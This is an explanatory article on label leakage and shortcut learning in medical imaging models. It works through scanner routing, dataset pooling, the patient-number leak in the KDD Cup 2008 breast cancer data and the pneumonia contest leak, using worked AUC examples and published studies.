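# Label leakage through scanner identifiers and collection artefacts, and when a shortcut is acceptable

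## How a CT scanner can reveal the diagnosis

Supervised machine learning builds a program, the model, from past cases that each come with the right answer. A training procedure finds a rule that reproduces those answers and can then run on new cases. The right answer is the *label*, the outcome that the developer trains the model to predict. In medical work on tumours, it is usually cancer or no cancer. The cases mostly come from ordinary hospital work. Hospitals scan people because someone is worried about them, choose the scanner partly by the level of concern, and file the results according to each department's habits. These practices leave traces in the data, some of which correlate with the diagnosis. *Label leakage* occurs when the way people collected or prepared the data gives the model information about the label that it could not legitimately use. A model with this problem can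 score very well in testing even if it has learned very little about disease.

In chapter 5 of *Designing Machine Learning Systems*, Chip Huyen (2022) gives the example of a developer who wants a model to detect signs of cancer in CT scans of the lung (cross-sectional X-ray images). The developer takes scans from hospital A, removes the doctors' diagnoses and trains the model. It does very well on other scans from hospital A but poorly on scans from hospital B. After a long investigation, the developer finds that when doctors at A suspect lung cancer, they send the patient to a more advanced machine, which produces slightly different images. The model had learned to tell the machines apart. Hospital B assigns patients to machines at random, so the look of a scan there is unrelated to what doctors suspected.

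Huyen begins the case with the word "Suppose" and gives no hospital, date or figure, so it should be read only as a teaching example. However, it is starting to be treated as fact. *Designing Machine Learning Systems: Data Leakage*, a blog summary of the chapter, lists it under "Real-World Examples". If a documented lung CT case with figures exists, it is not well known.

The nearest documented case in cancer comes from breast screening. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, a preprint funded by the company Whiterabbit AI, trained a model on breast X-rays from a university hospital in St. Louis and from a British National Health Service database. The images came from two models of scanner. In the American test set, 0.3% of the screening exams from the older scanner showed cancer, compared with 1.2% of those from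 the newer one. In the British set, which was enriched with cancer cases, the figures were 29.8% and 64.4%. These counts don't show that doctors chose the scanner because they suspected cancer, as in Huyen's story. But the scanner was correlated with the label, and the trained model generally gave higher cancer scores to exams from the newer scanner.

### The parts of the story

The doctors at hospital A are *routing* patients, which means sending them to particular equipment or sites for reasons related to the suspected disease. Routing changes the *prevalence* on each machine, which is the share of patients scanned there who have the disease. To exploit this difference, a model needs a *scanner identifier*, a field or an image trace that reveals which machine, or which type of machine, produced a scan. The field might be a line of text stored in the image file. The trace might be a difference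 in contrast or grain too slight to matter to a radiologist. Networks detect such traces very well. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, a network identified the scanner model from a hip X-ray with a near-perfect score.

A scanner identifier is a *collection artefact*, a trace of how staff acquired, stored, exported or numbered a record rather than a property of the patient's disease. Huyen's developer removed the diagnosis from the data but left the artefacts in. This mistake is easy to make because artefacts, unlike diagnoses, usually don't have a named column.

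A scanner's identity can reveal the diagnosis only if cancer prevalence differs between scanners. *LUCQUE* (2026), a lung screening dataset from Quebec, contains 1,539 CT studies from a Philips scanner and 139 from a Siemens scanner. If cancer is equally common in both groups, knowing which scanner was used doesn't help predict the diagnosis, even though the groups differ greatly in size.

A scanner can reveal the diagnosis even when a study uses the same machine for everyone. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a study of devices that form images from light and sound, points out that sensors wear, membranes drift and engineers update software. If a research team enrols its patients first and its healthy volunteers some months later, the device's condition can correlate with the label. The identifier then indicates when the scan was made, and the model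 can predict the label from the date, as it did from the machine at hospital A.

### What the machine alone is worth

An invented example shows how much the choice of scanner can reveal about a diagnosis. Hospital A has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have lung cancer. The doctors suspect cancer in 80 of these and send them to the advanced machine, scanner X. They also send 90 of the 900 patients without cancer.

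| | Scanner X | Other scanners | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |
| Prevalence | 47% | 2.4% | 10% |

Someone who knows only which scanner was used can estimate a patient's chance of cancer without looking at the lungs. The chance is 80/170, or 47%, for a patient scanned on scanner X, and 20/830, or 2.4%, for a patient scanned on any other machine.

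The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this clue. It is the share of cancer patients who went to X divided by the share of other patients who did. Here it is 0.8/0.1 = 8, which is higher than for many real clinical signs. Before anyone knows the machine, the odds of cancer are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Learning that the machine was X multiplies the odds by 8, which makes them 8 to 9. That is a probability of 8/17, or 47% again.

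Developers usually report a different number, the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. For a yes/no signal such as "scanner X or not", the AUC can be calculated from sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cancer patients for whom the signal is yes, here 80 of 100, or 0.8. Specificity is the share of patients without cancer for whom it is no, here 810 of 900, or 0.9.

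Now draw one patient with cancer and one without. With probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 the cancer patient went to X and the other did not, so the signal ranks the pair correctly. Both went to X with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and neither did with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. In those cases the signal ties, and a tie counts as half a success, which adds 0.13. The total is 0.85. Done with letters in place of numbers, the same sum always comes out at

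AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

and so (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85.

This model uses only the room in which the patient was scanned, yet its AUC of 0.85 would look respectable for a published lung model. The AUC reflects the doctors' judgement, because they chose the scanner according to whether they suspected cancer. Their suspicion caught 80% of the cancers and cleared 90% of the other patients.

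The same rule does no better than chance at hospital B. Suppose B also scans 17% of its patients on a scanner X, but chooses them at random. Then 17% of the patients with cancer and 17% of those without it are scanned on X, so the rule has a sensitivity of 0.17, a specificity of 0.83, and an AUC of 0.50. The AUC would still be 0.50 with any other percentage, because sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 under random assignment.

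Real models seldom run on the machine alone. They mix the leaked clue with some true skill, and the mixture is harder to see through. Imagine a model that can rank patients from the same machine with an AUC of 0.70, on the evidence of the lung, but which also places every scan from X above every scan from elsewhere. At hospital A it ranks correctly the 72% of pairs in which only the cancer patient went to X. It gets the reverse pairs wrong, and these are just 2% of the total. In the remaining 26% both patients went to the same kind of machine, and there the model has its honest 0.70. Altogether that makes 0.72 + 0.26 × 0.70 = 0.90. At hospital B, with 17% of patients on X at random, the same calculation gives 0.64. So the model falls from 0.90 to 0.64, and at B it does worse than its own skill would allow, because the bonus for scanner X now lands on the wrong people as often as on the right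 ones. (A less extreme model would let strong evidence from the lung outweigh the machine, and would fall less far.)

The *within-scanner AUC* stays the same throughout. It is computed only among scans from the same machine, so machine identity cannot help. In the example, it is 0.70 at both hospitals. For the rule that uses only the machine's identity, it is 0.50 everywhere, because all patients scanned on the same machine get the same score.

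Scanner identity reveals much more about the diagnosis in the invented hospital than it did in the mammography data. In the American test set of Tsue and colleagues, 88 of the 102 cancers and 7,497 of the 11,491 exams without cancer came from the newer scanner. By the formula above, scanner identity alone gives an AUC of about 0.61. In the British set, 56 of 590 cancers and 31 of 1,290 other exams came from the newer scanner, which gives an AUC of about 0.54. Yet the likelihood ratio for the newer scanner is close to 4 in the British set, against 1.3 in the American one. A clue can be strong for the few patients it applies to and still barely change the AUC, which averages over all patients, so a small gain in AUC does not prove that a leak is harmless.

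The within-scanner figures are fairly reassuring too. The preprint's final version of the model, trained on screening exams only, reached 0.925 on the older American scanner, 0.860 on the newer one and 0.882 on both together. Most of its performance therefore did not depend on identifying the scanner. However, the 0.925 is based on 14 cancers and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.867 to 0.978.

### Why the held-out test misses it

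Developers usually use a held-out test to check whether a model has merely memorised its examples. They set aside a random part of the data, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. This detects memorisation well, but it can't detect whether the model is using the scanner to predict the diagnosis.

Suppose the developer at hospital A holds out 200 of the 1,000 patients for testing. About 20 of them will have cancer, and about 16 of those 20 will have gone to scanner X. About 18 of the 180 patients without cancer will also have gone there. These proportions match the training data, apart from chance, so the scanner rule again scores about 0.85. A larger test set would only estimate that score more precisely. Cross-validation, which repeats the test with a different part of the data held out each time, would also give about 0.85. So would testing on next year's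 patients from hospital A, unless the hospital has changed its routing by then.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make the general form of this argument in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned their positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well: go by the shape, go by the position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The developer intended the network to use shape, but nothing in the data singles out that rule. As long as the test pictures come from the same source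 as the training pictures, all three rules score equally well, so the score can't show which one the network learned.

Scanner X has the same role here as the corner. Doctors want a rule based on the tumour, but a rule based on the scanner fits nearly as well, and training that rewards correct answers doesn't favour either one. More data from the same hospital does not change this. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets contain systematic biases of this kind.

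One definition describes a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions, such as the real world. *ShortKit-ML*, a recent toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical imaging, also makes instability part of its definition. These definitions are slightly too narrow for the scanner case, because a rule can ignore the tumour and keep working at hospital A as long as the hospital routes patients to scanners in the same way. It seems better to define a *shortcut* as a rule that predicts the label in the available data without using the evidence the task is meant to rest on. Whether such a rule fails somewhere has to be tested separately.

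The same problem occurs with pathology slides. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for a study of prostate biopsies, lists the slide scanner as an important confounding factor, because different scanners had digitised slides from groups of patients with different mixes of tumour grades. According to the protocol, validation results will be inflated if the validation data share this bias, and a model that relies on it will perform badly if only the training data have it.

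Another fault, also often called leakage, needs a different remedy. Huyen calls it group leakage. For example, a patient may have two lung scans a week apart, almost certainly with the same label, and a random split may put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The model can then do well on the second scan by recognising the patient. Exact or near copies of an image cause the same problem and can go unnoticed for years. Huyen cites work from 2019 that found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100 had copies in the training set. Researchers had used these two collections of everyday photographs since 2009.

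Group leakage undermines a test because part of the test data was also in the training data. Developers can fix this in the existing dataset by removing duplicates and putting all of a patient's scans on the same side of the split. These steps don't fix the scanner leak, which arises from how patients were assigned to scanners before anyone analysed the data, and which remains even when every test patient is new to the model. Tsue and colleagues split their data by patient, and the model still favoured the newer scanner.

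Both faults are forms of leakage. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a page of software documentation, describes a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that counted 329 papers in 17 scientific fields whose findings did not hold up after correction for leakage. The survey treats overlap between training and test data, the use of illegitimate features, and testing on the wrong population as separate categories. The scanner leak fits either of the last two, since one can say that the model used an input it should not have had or that hospital A's patients were the wrong people to test it on.

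### What a second hospital adds

Huyen's developer discovered the problem through an *external test*, an evaluation on data from a site that contributed nothing to training. This is much harder to pass than a held-out test, and a model that fails it should not be used at the new site. But a drop in performance at hospital B does not by itself prove that the scanner leaked the label at hospital A, because differences between scanners can also lower the performance of a model that didn't use the shortcut.

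*Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) compared two versions of each raw lung scan from an American screening trial, one reconstructed with a soft kernel and the other with a sharp one. A kernel is the filter that turns the machine's raw measurements into a picture, and a sharp one brings out fine detail but adds noise. Both versions showed the same patient and tumour at the same moment, yet the study reports that the kernel made an AI detector's measurements of lung nodules unstable. A model that looks for nodules as its developer intended may therefore perform less well at another hospital because the technicians there prefer a different kernel. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) likewise treats the variety of scanners as an obstacle to moving models between clinics, even when no label has leaked.

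Patients differ as well. *Performance of Lung Cancer Prediction Models* (2025) tested eight models on nine groups totalling more than 4,000 people. Some had nodules found in screening, some had nodules found by chance, and some were already due for a biopsy. No model was best in every group, but that probably doesn't mean all eight relied on scanner differences.

A good result at hospital B can also mislead. If B sends its suspicious cases to a newer machine of the same make, the shortcut still works there and the model passes the external test. In Huyen's story, the test exposes the leak because B assigns machines at random, and the developer has to know that it does. Huyen notes that without knowing the hospitals had different machines and procedures, nobody could easily have worked out why the model failed.

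### When the information counts as leaked

Huyen defines data leakage as a form of the label getting into the features (the model's inputs) when the same information is not available at inference, when the model is in use. The clearest cases involve information recorded after *prediction time*, the moment when the deployed model must give its answer. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* examined models that predict how a hospital stay will end and found diagnostic codes among their inputs, although staff finalise these codes only after the stay ends. Some of the models predicted death in hospital, and the codes included one for brain death, which a clinician at the bedside could not have supplied as an input.

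The scanner fits this definition less well. When a scan arrives at hospital A, staff know which machine made it, and the model has that information in production as it did in training. The information is missing only at hospital B. By this definition, Huyen's example is a leak if the model is meant for B, but less clearly one if the model is meant to stay at A.

Other definitions don't remove the difficulty. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, counts an input as leakage if it derives from the label or is causally downstream of it. This works well for the models in the audit, which received a questionnaire as input and were trained on a label that came from the questionnaire's score. Taken literally, it would also forbid the shadow of a tumour on a CT scan, because the cancer causes the shadow. The audit's examples (treatment decisions, measurements made after the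 outcome, labels produced by a fixed rule) suggest a narrower definition, limited to inputs that exist because somebody had already reached or begun to reach the answer. That would include the choice of scanner X, since a doctor had begun to reach the diagnosis.

All these definitions are attempts to define a *legitimate feature*, an input the model may use given when it becomes known, how it arises and what the model is for. So nobody can tell from the data alone whether the scanner is legitimate. A hospital that wants a second opinion on its doctors' suspicions gains nothing from a model that repeats them, but one deciding whose scan a radiologist should read first might reasonably take those suspicions into account.

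### How collection writes in the label

Routing can reveal the diagnosis even when the machine is inexpensive. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes a pneumonia model that had learned to associate the disease with a portable X-ray machine. Collection can also reveal the diagnosis through *pooling*, the merging of data from sources in which the label has different frequencies, and the effect can be larger. In the combined American and British test set of Tsue and colleagues, the country of origin alone would give an AUC of about 0.88, since 590 of the 692 cancers were British and 11,491 of the 12,781 other exams were American. Their original model scored 0.945 on the combined set but only 0.838 on the American exams and 0.892 on the British ones. Another problem, which is easier to overlook, is processing each class differently. *Why do probabilistic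 clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers may cut the records of sick patients at the onset of the disease but let the other patients' records run to discharge, so that a long stay or coming off a ventilator indicates "no sepsis". The same article explains that if someone collects mostly positive and mostly negative cases from separate sources and then numbers the patients source by source, a low number can predict disease. Something similar happened with the patient numbers in the breast cancer data of the KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining competition. Traces of treatment and examination can also reveal the diagnosis, because they show that a clinician had already suspected or found the disease. Surgeons draw on skin they plan to cut, and these markings have raised a model's melanoma scores. *Detecting Shortcuts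 in Medical Images* (2022) cites models for collapsed lung that relied on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert after finding the collapse.

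## Patient numbers in the KDD Cup 2008 breast cancer data

The KDD Cup is a yearly competition held alongside a large data mining conference. The 2008 contest was on the early detection of breast cancer from X-rays. In *KDD Cup 2008 and the Workshop on Mining Medical Data*, Krishnapuram (2008) invited entries on data from Siemens Medical Solutions. A team from IBM Research and Tel Aviv University won both tasks, partly by using the patient number, which had no medical content. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) explain in *Breast Cancer Identification* how they found the leak and how much it helped. In *Medical Data Mining*, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) compare it with a different leak in a pneumonia contest that the same team won in 2008.

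### The data and the two tasks

Siemens gave the contestants training data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Each patient had four images, two views of each breast. Siemens's software had already marked 102,294 possible tumours in these images, about 60 per patient. Only 623 of these "candidates", as the organisers called them, were cancerous. For each candidate, the contestants received its position in the image and 117 numerical features, with no explanation of what they measured. A separate test set, whose labels the organisers withheld, had another 94,730 candidates, according to *Efficient Training for Imbalance Data and Threshold Analysis for Self-training* (Chang, 2009), a master's thesis that used the same data.

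Task 1 was to rank the candidate spots from most to least suspicious. The scoring imitated a radiologist working down the list from the top. Each harmless spot she looks at is a false alarm, and she finds a cancer patient when she reaches any one of that patient's cancerous spots. The free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve plots the share of cancer patients found against the number of false alarms per image. The contest score was the area under this curve between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms per image, or about one false alarm per patient. A perfect score was 0.1 because that range is 0.1 wide.

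Task 2 was to list as many patients as possible who were surely healthy, so that a radiologist could skip them. A single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry.

### What the numbers gave away

Nobody would normally feed a patient number to a cancer model. The team came across the leak by plotting the candidates, with the patient number along one axis and the score from a simple model along the other, and marking which candidates were cancerous. The patients fell into three separate ranges:

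| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

The top range splits again at 4,870,000. All 18 of its cancer patients had numbers below that, along with only 3 healthy patients. The other 1,023 patients in the range had higher numbers, and none had cancer. Someone could therefore have correctly ruled out cancer in 60% of the training patients using only their numbers and no mammograms.

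The team chose the cutoff of 4,870,000 after looking at the labels, so its exact position could be partly due to chance. The test set was a fair check because the team had to submit its answers without seeing the test labels. The task 2 results showed that the cutoff also worked on the test patients.

### What the patient number was worth

For task 2, the team scored each patient by their most suspicious candidate, ranked patients from least to most suspicious, and counted how many came before the first cancer. Adding the patient number raised that count from about 200 training patients to about 1,100. On these figures, a radiologist could skip 64% of patients instead of 12%.

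The cancers that cut the shorter list off belonged to patients with numbers just below 4,870,000. A model that used only the 117 features rated these patients as unlikely to have cancer, and adding the patient number corrected the mistake. In a hospital with a different numbering system, the model that uses patient numbers could clear a woman with cancer because her number was high.

The team submitted a list of 1,020 test patients. Nearly all of them came from the group of about 970 test patients with numbers above the line, which the team's models ranked first. The entry won, which means none of the listed patients had cancer. Perlich and colleagues attribute the large gap between their result and the next best to the patient number.

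The patient number made much less difference in task 1. When the winners added the number range as an input, their score on half of the training patients rose from 0.0834 to 0.0882. That half contained 59 cancer patients, and finding one more of them throughout the scoring window adds 0.1/59, or about 0.0017, so the gain amounts to roughly three extra patients. The winners give no confidence interval for it. Their other successful steps, averaging several models and reordering the list so that more patients appeared near the top, together added as much, raising the score from 0.0882 to 0.0930. On the contest's test set they scored 0.0933, against 0.089 for the runner-up. That margin is slightly smaller than the gain from the patient number, so the leak may have decided task 1 as well, though the two figures come from different patients.

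The results differ between the tasks because the patient number helps to identify a patient with cancer, which is all that Task 2 required, but doesn't indicate which of her 60 or so candidates is the tumour. Another possible reason, more troubling for the contest as a whole, is that the 117 features already contained some of the same information as the patient number. In that case, adding the number would change little, and the score of 0.0834 would itself be too high.

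### Would deleting the number have been enough?

Perlich and colleagues suspected that deleting the patient number column would not have fixed the leak. If the patients in different number ranges came from different sources, their images might also differ slightly, for example in average brightness, and the 117 features would then differ too. A model could use those features to identify the source without the patient number.

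They tested this by training a model to predict which range a patient's number fell in, using only the 117 features. The model was a logistic regression, a standard method that gives each input a weight and adds up the weighted inputs. They used only candidates that were not cancerous, because cancer was far more common in some ranges than in others and a model that saw the tumours could have guessed the range from them.

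The model used single candidate spots to identify patients numbered below 20,000 with an AUC of 0.865 and patients numbered above 4,870,000 with an AUC of 0.75. A model that combined all 60 or so spots from one patient would probably do better.

So the features partly revealed whether a patient belonged to the group with by far the most patients with cancer or to the large group with none. Even without the ID column, a cancer model could learn to raise its scores for the first group and lower them for the second. Perlich and colleagues conclude that every contestant probably benefited from the leak without knowing it and that all the reported results are likely to be inflated.

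In later work, Chang combined three standard models trained on the 117 features, without the patient number, and reached 89% of the maximum score in task 1, close to the winners' 93%. But if the features contain the same leak as the patient number, this score is a poor measure of how well the combined model detects cancer.

The test shows that a cancer model could have used the group, but not how much any model did. It also cannot separate differences between machines from differences between patients. Women in the group with many cancers may have been older or had denser breasts, for instance, and some of the harmless spots came from women who also had a tumour. Part of the 0.865 may therefore reflect real differences in breast tissue rather than the equipment.

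A more direct check would be to measure how well the models detect cancer within each range of patient numbers, as a within-scanner AUC does for each scanner. This is nearly impossible in this dataset because only the range below 20,000 includes a reasonable number of both cancer patients and healthy patients. In the middle range, just 1% of the 414 patients had cancer. Only three patients between 4,000,000 and 4,870,000 were healthy, and none above 4,870,000 had cancer.

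### Why the groups differed

The winners guessed that the data came from several medical institutions, perhaps with different equipment. One source might have been a screening centre, where few patients have cancer, and another a hospital that treats it. According to a footnote in the report, the organisers later gave a different explanation, that they had combined examples from different time periods to increase the number of positive cases.

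The organisers knew how they had built the dataset, so their account deserves more weight. But in their very short footnote, they don't say which periods match which number ranges or whether the equipment changed between periods. The machines could easily have been different, in which case the winners were partly right.

Both explanations involve pooling, which the organisers had a sensible reason to do. Cancer is rare in screening, so a training set built from ordinary screening records contains very few cancers, and adding cases from elsewhere is a natural solution.

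An invented example shows how easily this creates a leak. A developer has records from 1,000 screening patients, 10 of whom have cancer. To get more cancer cases, she adds 200 patients from a specialist clinic, 100 of whom have cancer.

| | Screening | Clinic | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| No cancer | 990 | 100 | 1,090 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |

Her dataset now has 110 cancers instead of 10, but 100 of the 110 come from the clinic, and 990 of the 1,090 patients without cancer come from screening. The rule "from the clinic, therefore cancer" has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.91, so its AUC is also 0.91. Within either source, its AUC is 0.50, which is no better than chance.

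Here, the developer creates the link when she decides which records to add, which may be years after the scans. Unlike at Huyen's hospital A, no doctor has to suspect anything or choose a machine.

When a record's source is related to its label, any trace of the source also carries information about the label. Patient numbers are a likely trace because computer systems often assign them in order or in blocks. Rosset and colleagues point out that even when a hospital protects privacy by replacing a real identifier, such as a social security number, with a computer-generated one, the new number can still carry information about when and where the record was made. They allow that a patient's group could be a fair input if it had nothing to do with her having cancer.

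### Gaps in the pneumonia records

Data preparation can also create a leak that wasn't in the original records. Perlich and colleagues mention two earlier KDD Cups where this happened. In 2000 the organisers left internal testing patterns in the data, and in 2007 the way they prepared the data for one task exposed part of the answer to another. The 2008 pneumonia contest is the most instructive case because the organisers created the leak while trying to prevent one.

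INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, ran the contest. *INFORMS Data Mining Contest* (Street, 2008) announced it as a problem of deciding who should receive antibiotics in advance to prevent infections caught in hospital, and at what cost. The records did not say directly which infections began in hospital, so the organisers simplified the task to ranking hospital visits by the probability that the patient had any diagnosis of pneumonia. The data came in four linked files, covering hospital stays, medications, medical conditions and demographics. Three of them contained the standard codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses, so the answer appeared in several places.

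The organisers therefore had to remove pneumonia from the test files. According to Street (2008), in *Part 1 submission instructions*, they deleted all pneumonia codes from the hospital file and every record with a pneumonia code from the medication and conditions files. They also removed a second set of diagnosis codes from the medication file. Street wrote that the aim was "to (I hope) remove any leakers". An organiser explained on the contest's blog, INFORMS Data Mining Contest (2008), that other diagnoses stayed in place.

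That left a hole wherever pneumonia had been a patient's only diagnosis. Many rows in the hospital file had no diagnosis for innocent reasons, and the winners suspected that these were mostly accounting entries. But another field, SPECCOND, showed whether a row concerned a medical condition. These invented rows show the effect:

| Row in the hospital file | Diagnoses before deletion | Diagnoses after deletion | SPECCOND |
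|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia only | pneumonia | none | 1 |
| Pneumonia and diabetes | pneumonia, diabetes | diabetes | 1 |
| Broken hip | hip fracture | hip fracture | 1 |
| Billing entry | none | none | blank |

After the deletion, a row with a medical condition but no diagnosis could only be a pneumonia case. Rosset and colleagues report that every such row in the test data was positive.

They estimated that the leak alone gave an AUC of about 0.84. A yes/no flag with no false positives would have to catch 68% of the pneumonia cases to reach that figure. The leak probably identified a smaller share, because it also marked some rows as certain negatives. The winning entry scored 0.88. KDnuggets (2008) reported that the runner-up, the analytics company LatentView, scored 0.8304, slightly below the estimate for the leak alone. The company said its model scored patients on their risk of catching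 pneumonia in hospital, a much stronger claim than the simplified task could support.

The winners of the breast cancer contest knowingly used the patient number, whereas in the pneumonia contest it was easy to exploit the leak by accident. The number of diagnoses a patient has is a reasonable input, since it gives some idea of how ill the person is. Rosset and colleagues got an AUC of 0.80 when they put it into a logistic regression as a numeric variable, and 0.88 when they treated it as a set of categories (no diagnoses, one, two and so on).

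Treating the number of diagnoses as a set of categories improves the results because each count then gets its own weight, and the model can give a large one to "none". If the number is treated as an ordinary quantity, each additional diagnosis has to push the model's score in the same direction, so the model can't single out patients who have none. A developer could switch to categories as routine tuning and be pleased with the improvement.

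The winners' own software automatically searched the linked files and built new inputs from them. The resulting model also reached 0.88 without any input that described the leak. Rosset and colleagues concluded that the software had probably captured the leak somehow.

A held-out test would not have revealed the leak. The contestants had to prepare their own training data, and anyone who deleted the pneumonia codes to match the contest's test files would have reproduced the same gaps, so the rule would work in training, in the held-out test and in the contest. On a hospital ward, nobody deletes pneumonia from a record before a model predicts it. An empty record there may belong to a patient who has just arrived, and the model would treat it as a sign of pneumonia.

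## Scanner and hospital traces in the image itself

Deleting the patient number would not have fixed the KDD Cup data, because the winners could still predict a patient's number range from the image features. Medical scans have the same problem. A scan file usually has a header with text fields that may give the manufacturer, scanner model, hospital and date. A developer can strip the header in minutes, but the pixels also depend on the machine, its settings and the software that stored the picture, and a network can learn to recognise all of these.

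Stripping the header can even make the leak harder to find, because nobody can compute a within-scanner AUC without a record of which machine took each scan.

### Where the trace comes from

In X-ray and CT imaging, the first traces come from the detector, which turns X-rays into electrical signals. Some of its elements are slightly more sensitive than others, and calibration doesn't remove these differences completely. The signal also contains random noise, which is more visible at lower radiation doses. Two departments with identical machines but different dose settings therefore produce images with different levels of noise.

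A CT scanner calculates a picture from measurements taken at many angles. Staff choose the reconstruction kernel, the slice thickness and often a noise-reduction method, usually by picking a preset for the type of examination. All of these change the texture of the image. If a hospital had a special preset for suspected tumours, that preset would mark those patients' scans even if everyone was scanned on the same machine. Ordinary X-rays skip this calculation, but the manufacturer's software still sharpens edges and adjusts contrast, in ways that differ between manufacturers.

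Compression and resizing leave further traces. JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks and discards fine detail within each, so a heavily compressed image has faint block edges. Shrinking a large image and a small one to the same size removes more detail from the large one. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) reports a likely example in KAU-BCMD, a public collection of mammograms (breast X-rays). The normal and the suspicious images had different pixel dimensions. After the researchers resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels, four simple measures of sharpness and contrast still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.847. Some of that separation may come from differences in the breasts themselves, but none of the four measures is designed to detect tumours.

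Other traces are easy to see. Technicians place small metal markers next to the patient to show left and right, and hospitals differ in which markers they use and where they put them. Some systems also write text into the picture, and deleting the header does not remove this "burned-in" text.

Pathology slides go through more steps, most of them done by hand. A laboratory freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin, cuts a thin slice, stains it with two dyes (blue-purple haematoxylin and pink eosin) and digitises the slide with a scanner. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) explain in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that freezing and fixing leave different artefacts, that the colours depend on the dye recipe and staining time, and that scanners differ in calibration and resolution.

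Researchers can usually show that a network can identify where an image came from. Showing which scanner or hospital traces it uses is much harder, and few studies have tried.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays work at other hospitals. The study used 158,323 X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of these, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images were labelled positive for pneumonia.

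They trained one network to name the hospital system from the image alone. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The metal markers were a strong clue but not a necessary one. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions each pointed to the NIH with at least 95% certainty. (The network's regions draw on the pixels around them, so this doesn't prove that a small cropped piece would be enough.)

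For the pneumonia test, they trained three models, one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The scores below are AUCs on patients who were not in the training data.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

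Nearly all the gain from pooling, which brought the score to 0.931, came from distinguishing the hospitals. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scores 0.861 on the same test set. Pooling did little to help the model distinguish two patients from the same hospital. Within each hospital, the pooled model was about as good as the model trained there alone, with 0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 against 0.750 at the NIH.

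The pooled model also had the highest score in Indiana, where anything it had learned about the other two hospitals should have been useless. Indiana contributed only 39 images with pneumonia, so the ranking of the three models there is uncertain. The results give no evidence that pooling made the model worse at a new hospital, but pooling did make the reported performance much too optimistic.

But the three sources differed in much more than prevalence. Mount Sinai's patients were older, and most of its images came from portable machines, which are used for people too ill to go to the radiology department. Its labels were also looser, because the software that extracted them from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia even when it was mentioned only as a possibility. To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai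 and 10,000 from the NIH. They kept pneumonia at 5% of patients in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

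The more the hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, the better the model seemed to perform in the internal test. Gains of this size are plausible. In the first row, 990 of the 1,000 patients with pneumonia and 9,010 of the 19,000 without it came from Mount Sinai, so knowing only the hospital gives an AUC of about 0.76. Suppose a model ranks every Mount Sinai patient above all the others, and ranks patients within each hospital with an AUC of 0.80, as the earlier model did at Mount Sinai. The calculation used for the invented hospital A then gives an overall AUC of 0.90, almost exactly the measured figure.

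In Indiana, all four unequal sets gave lower scores than the balanced one. The evidence for this is weaker than for the internal gains, because the 95% confidence intervals for the lowest score (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced model (0.645 to 0.819) overlap. Since all four scores were lower, some real harm is likely, but 39 cases are too few to tell how much.

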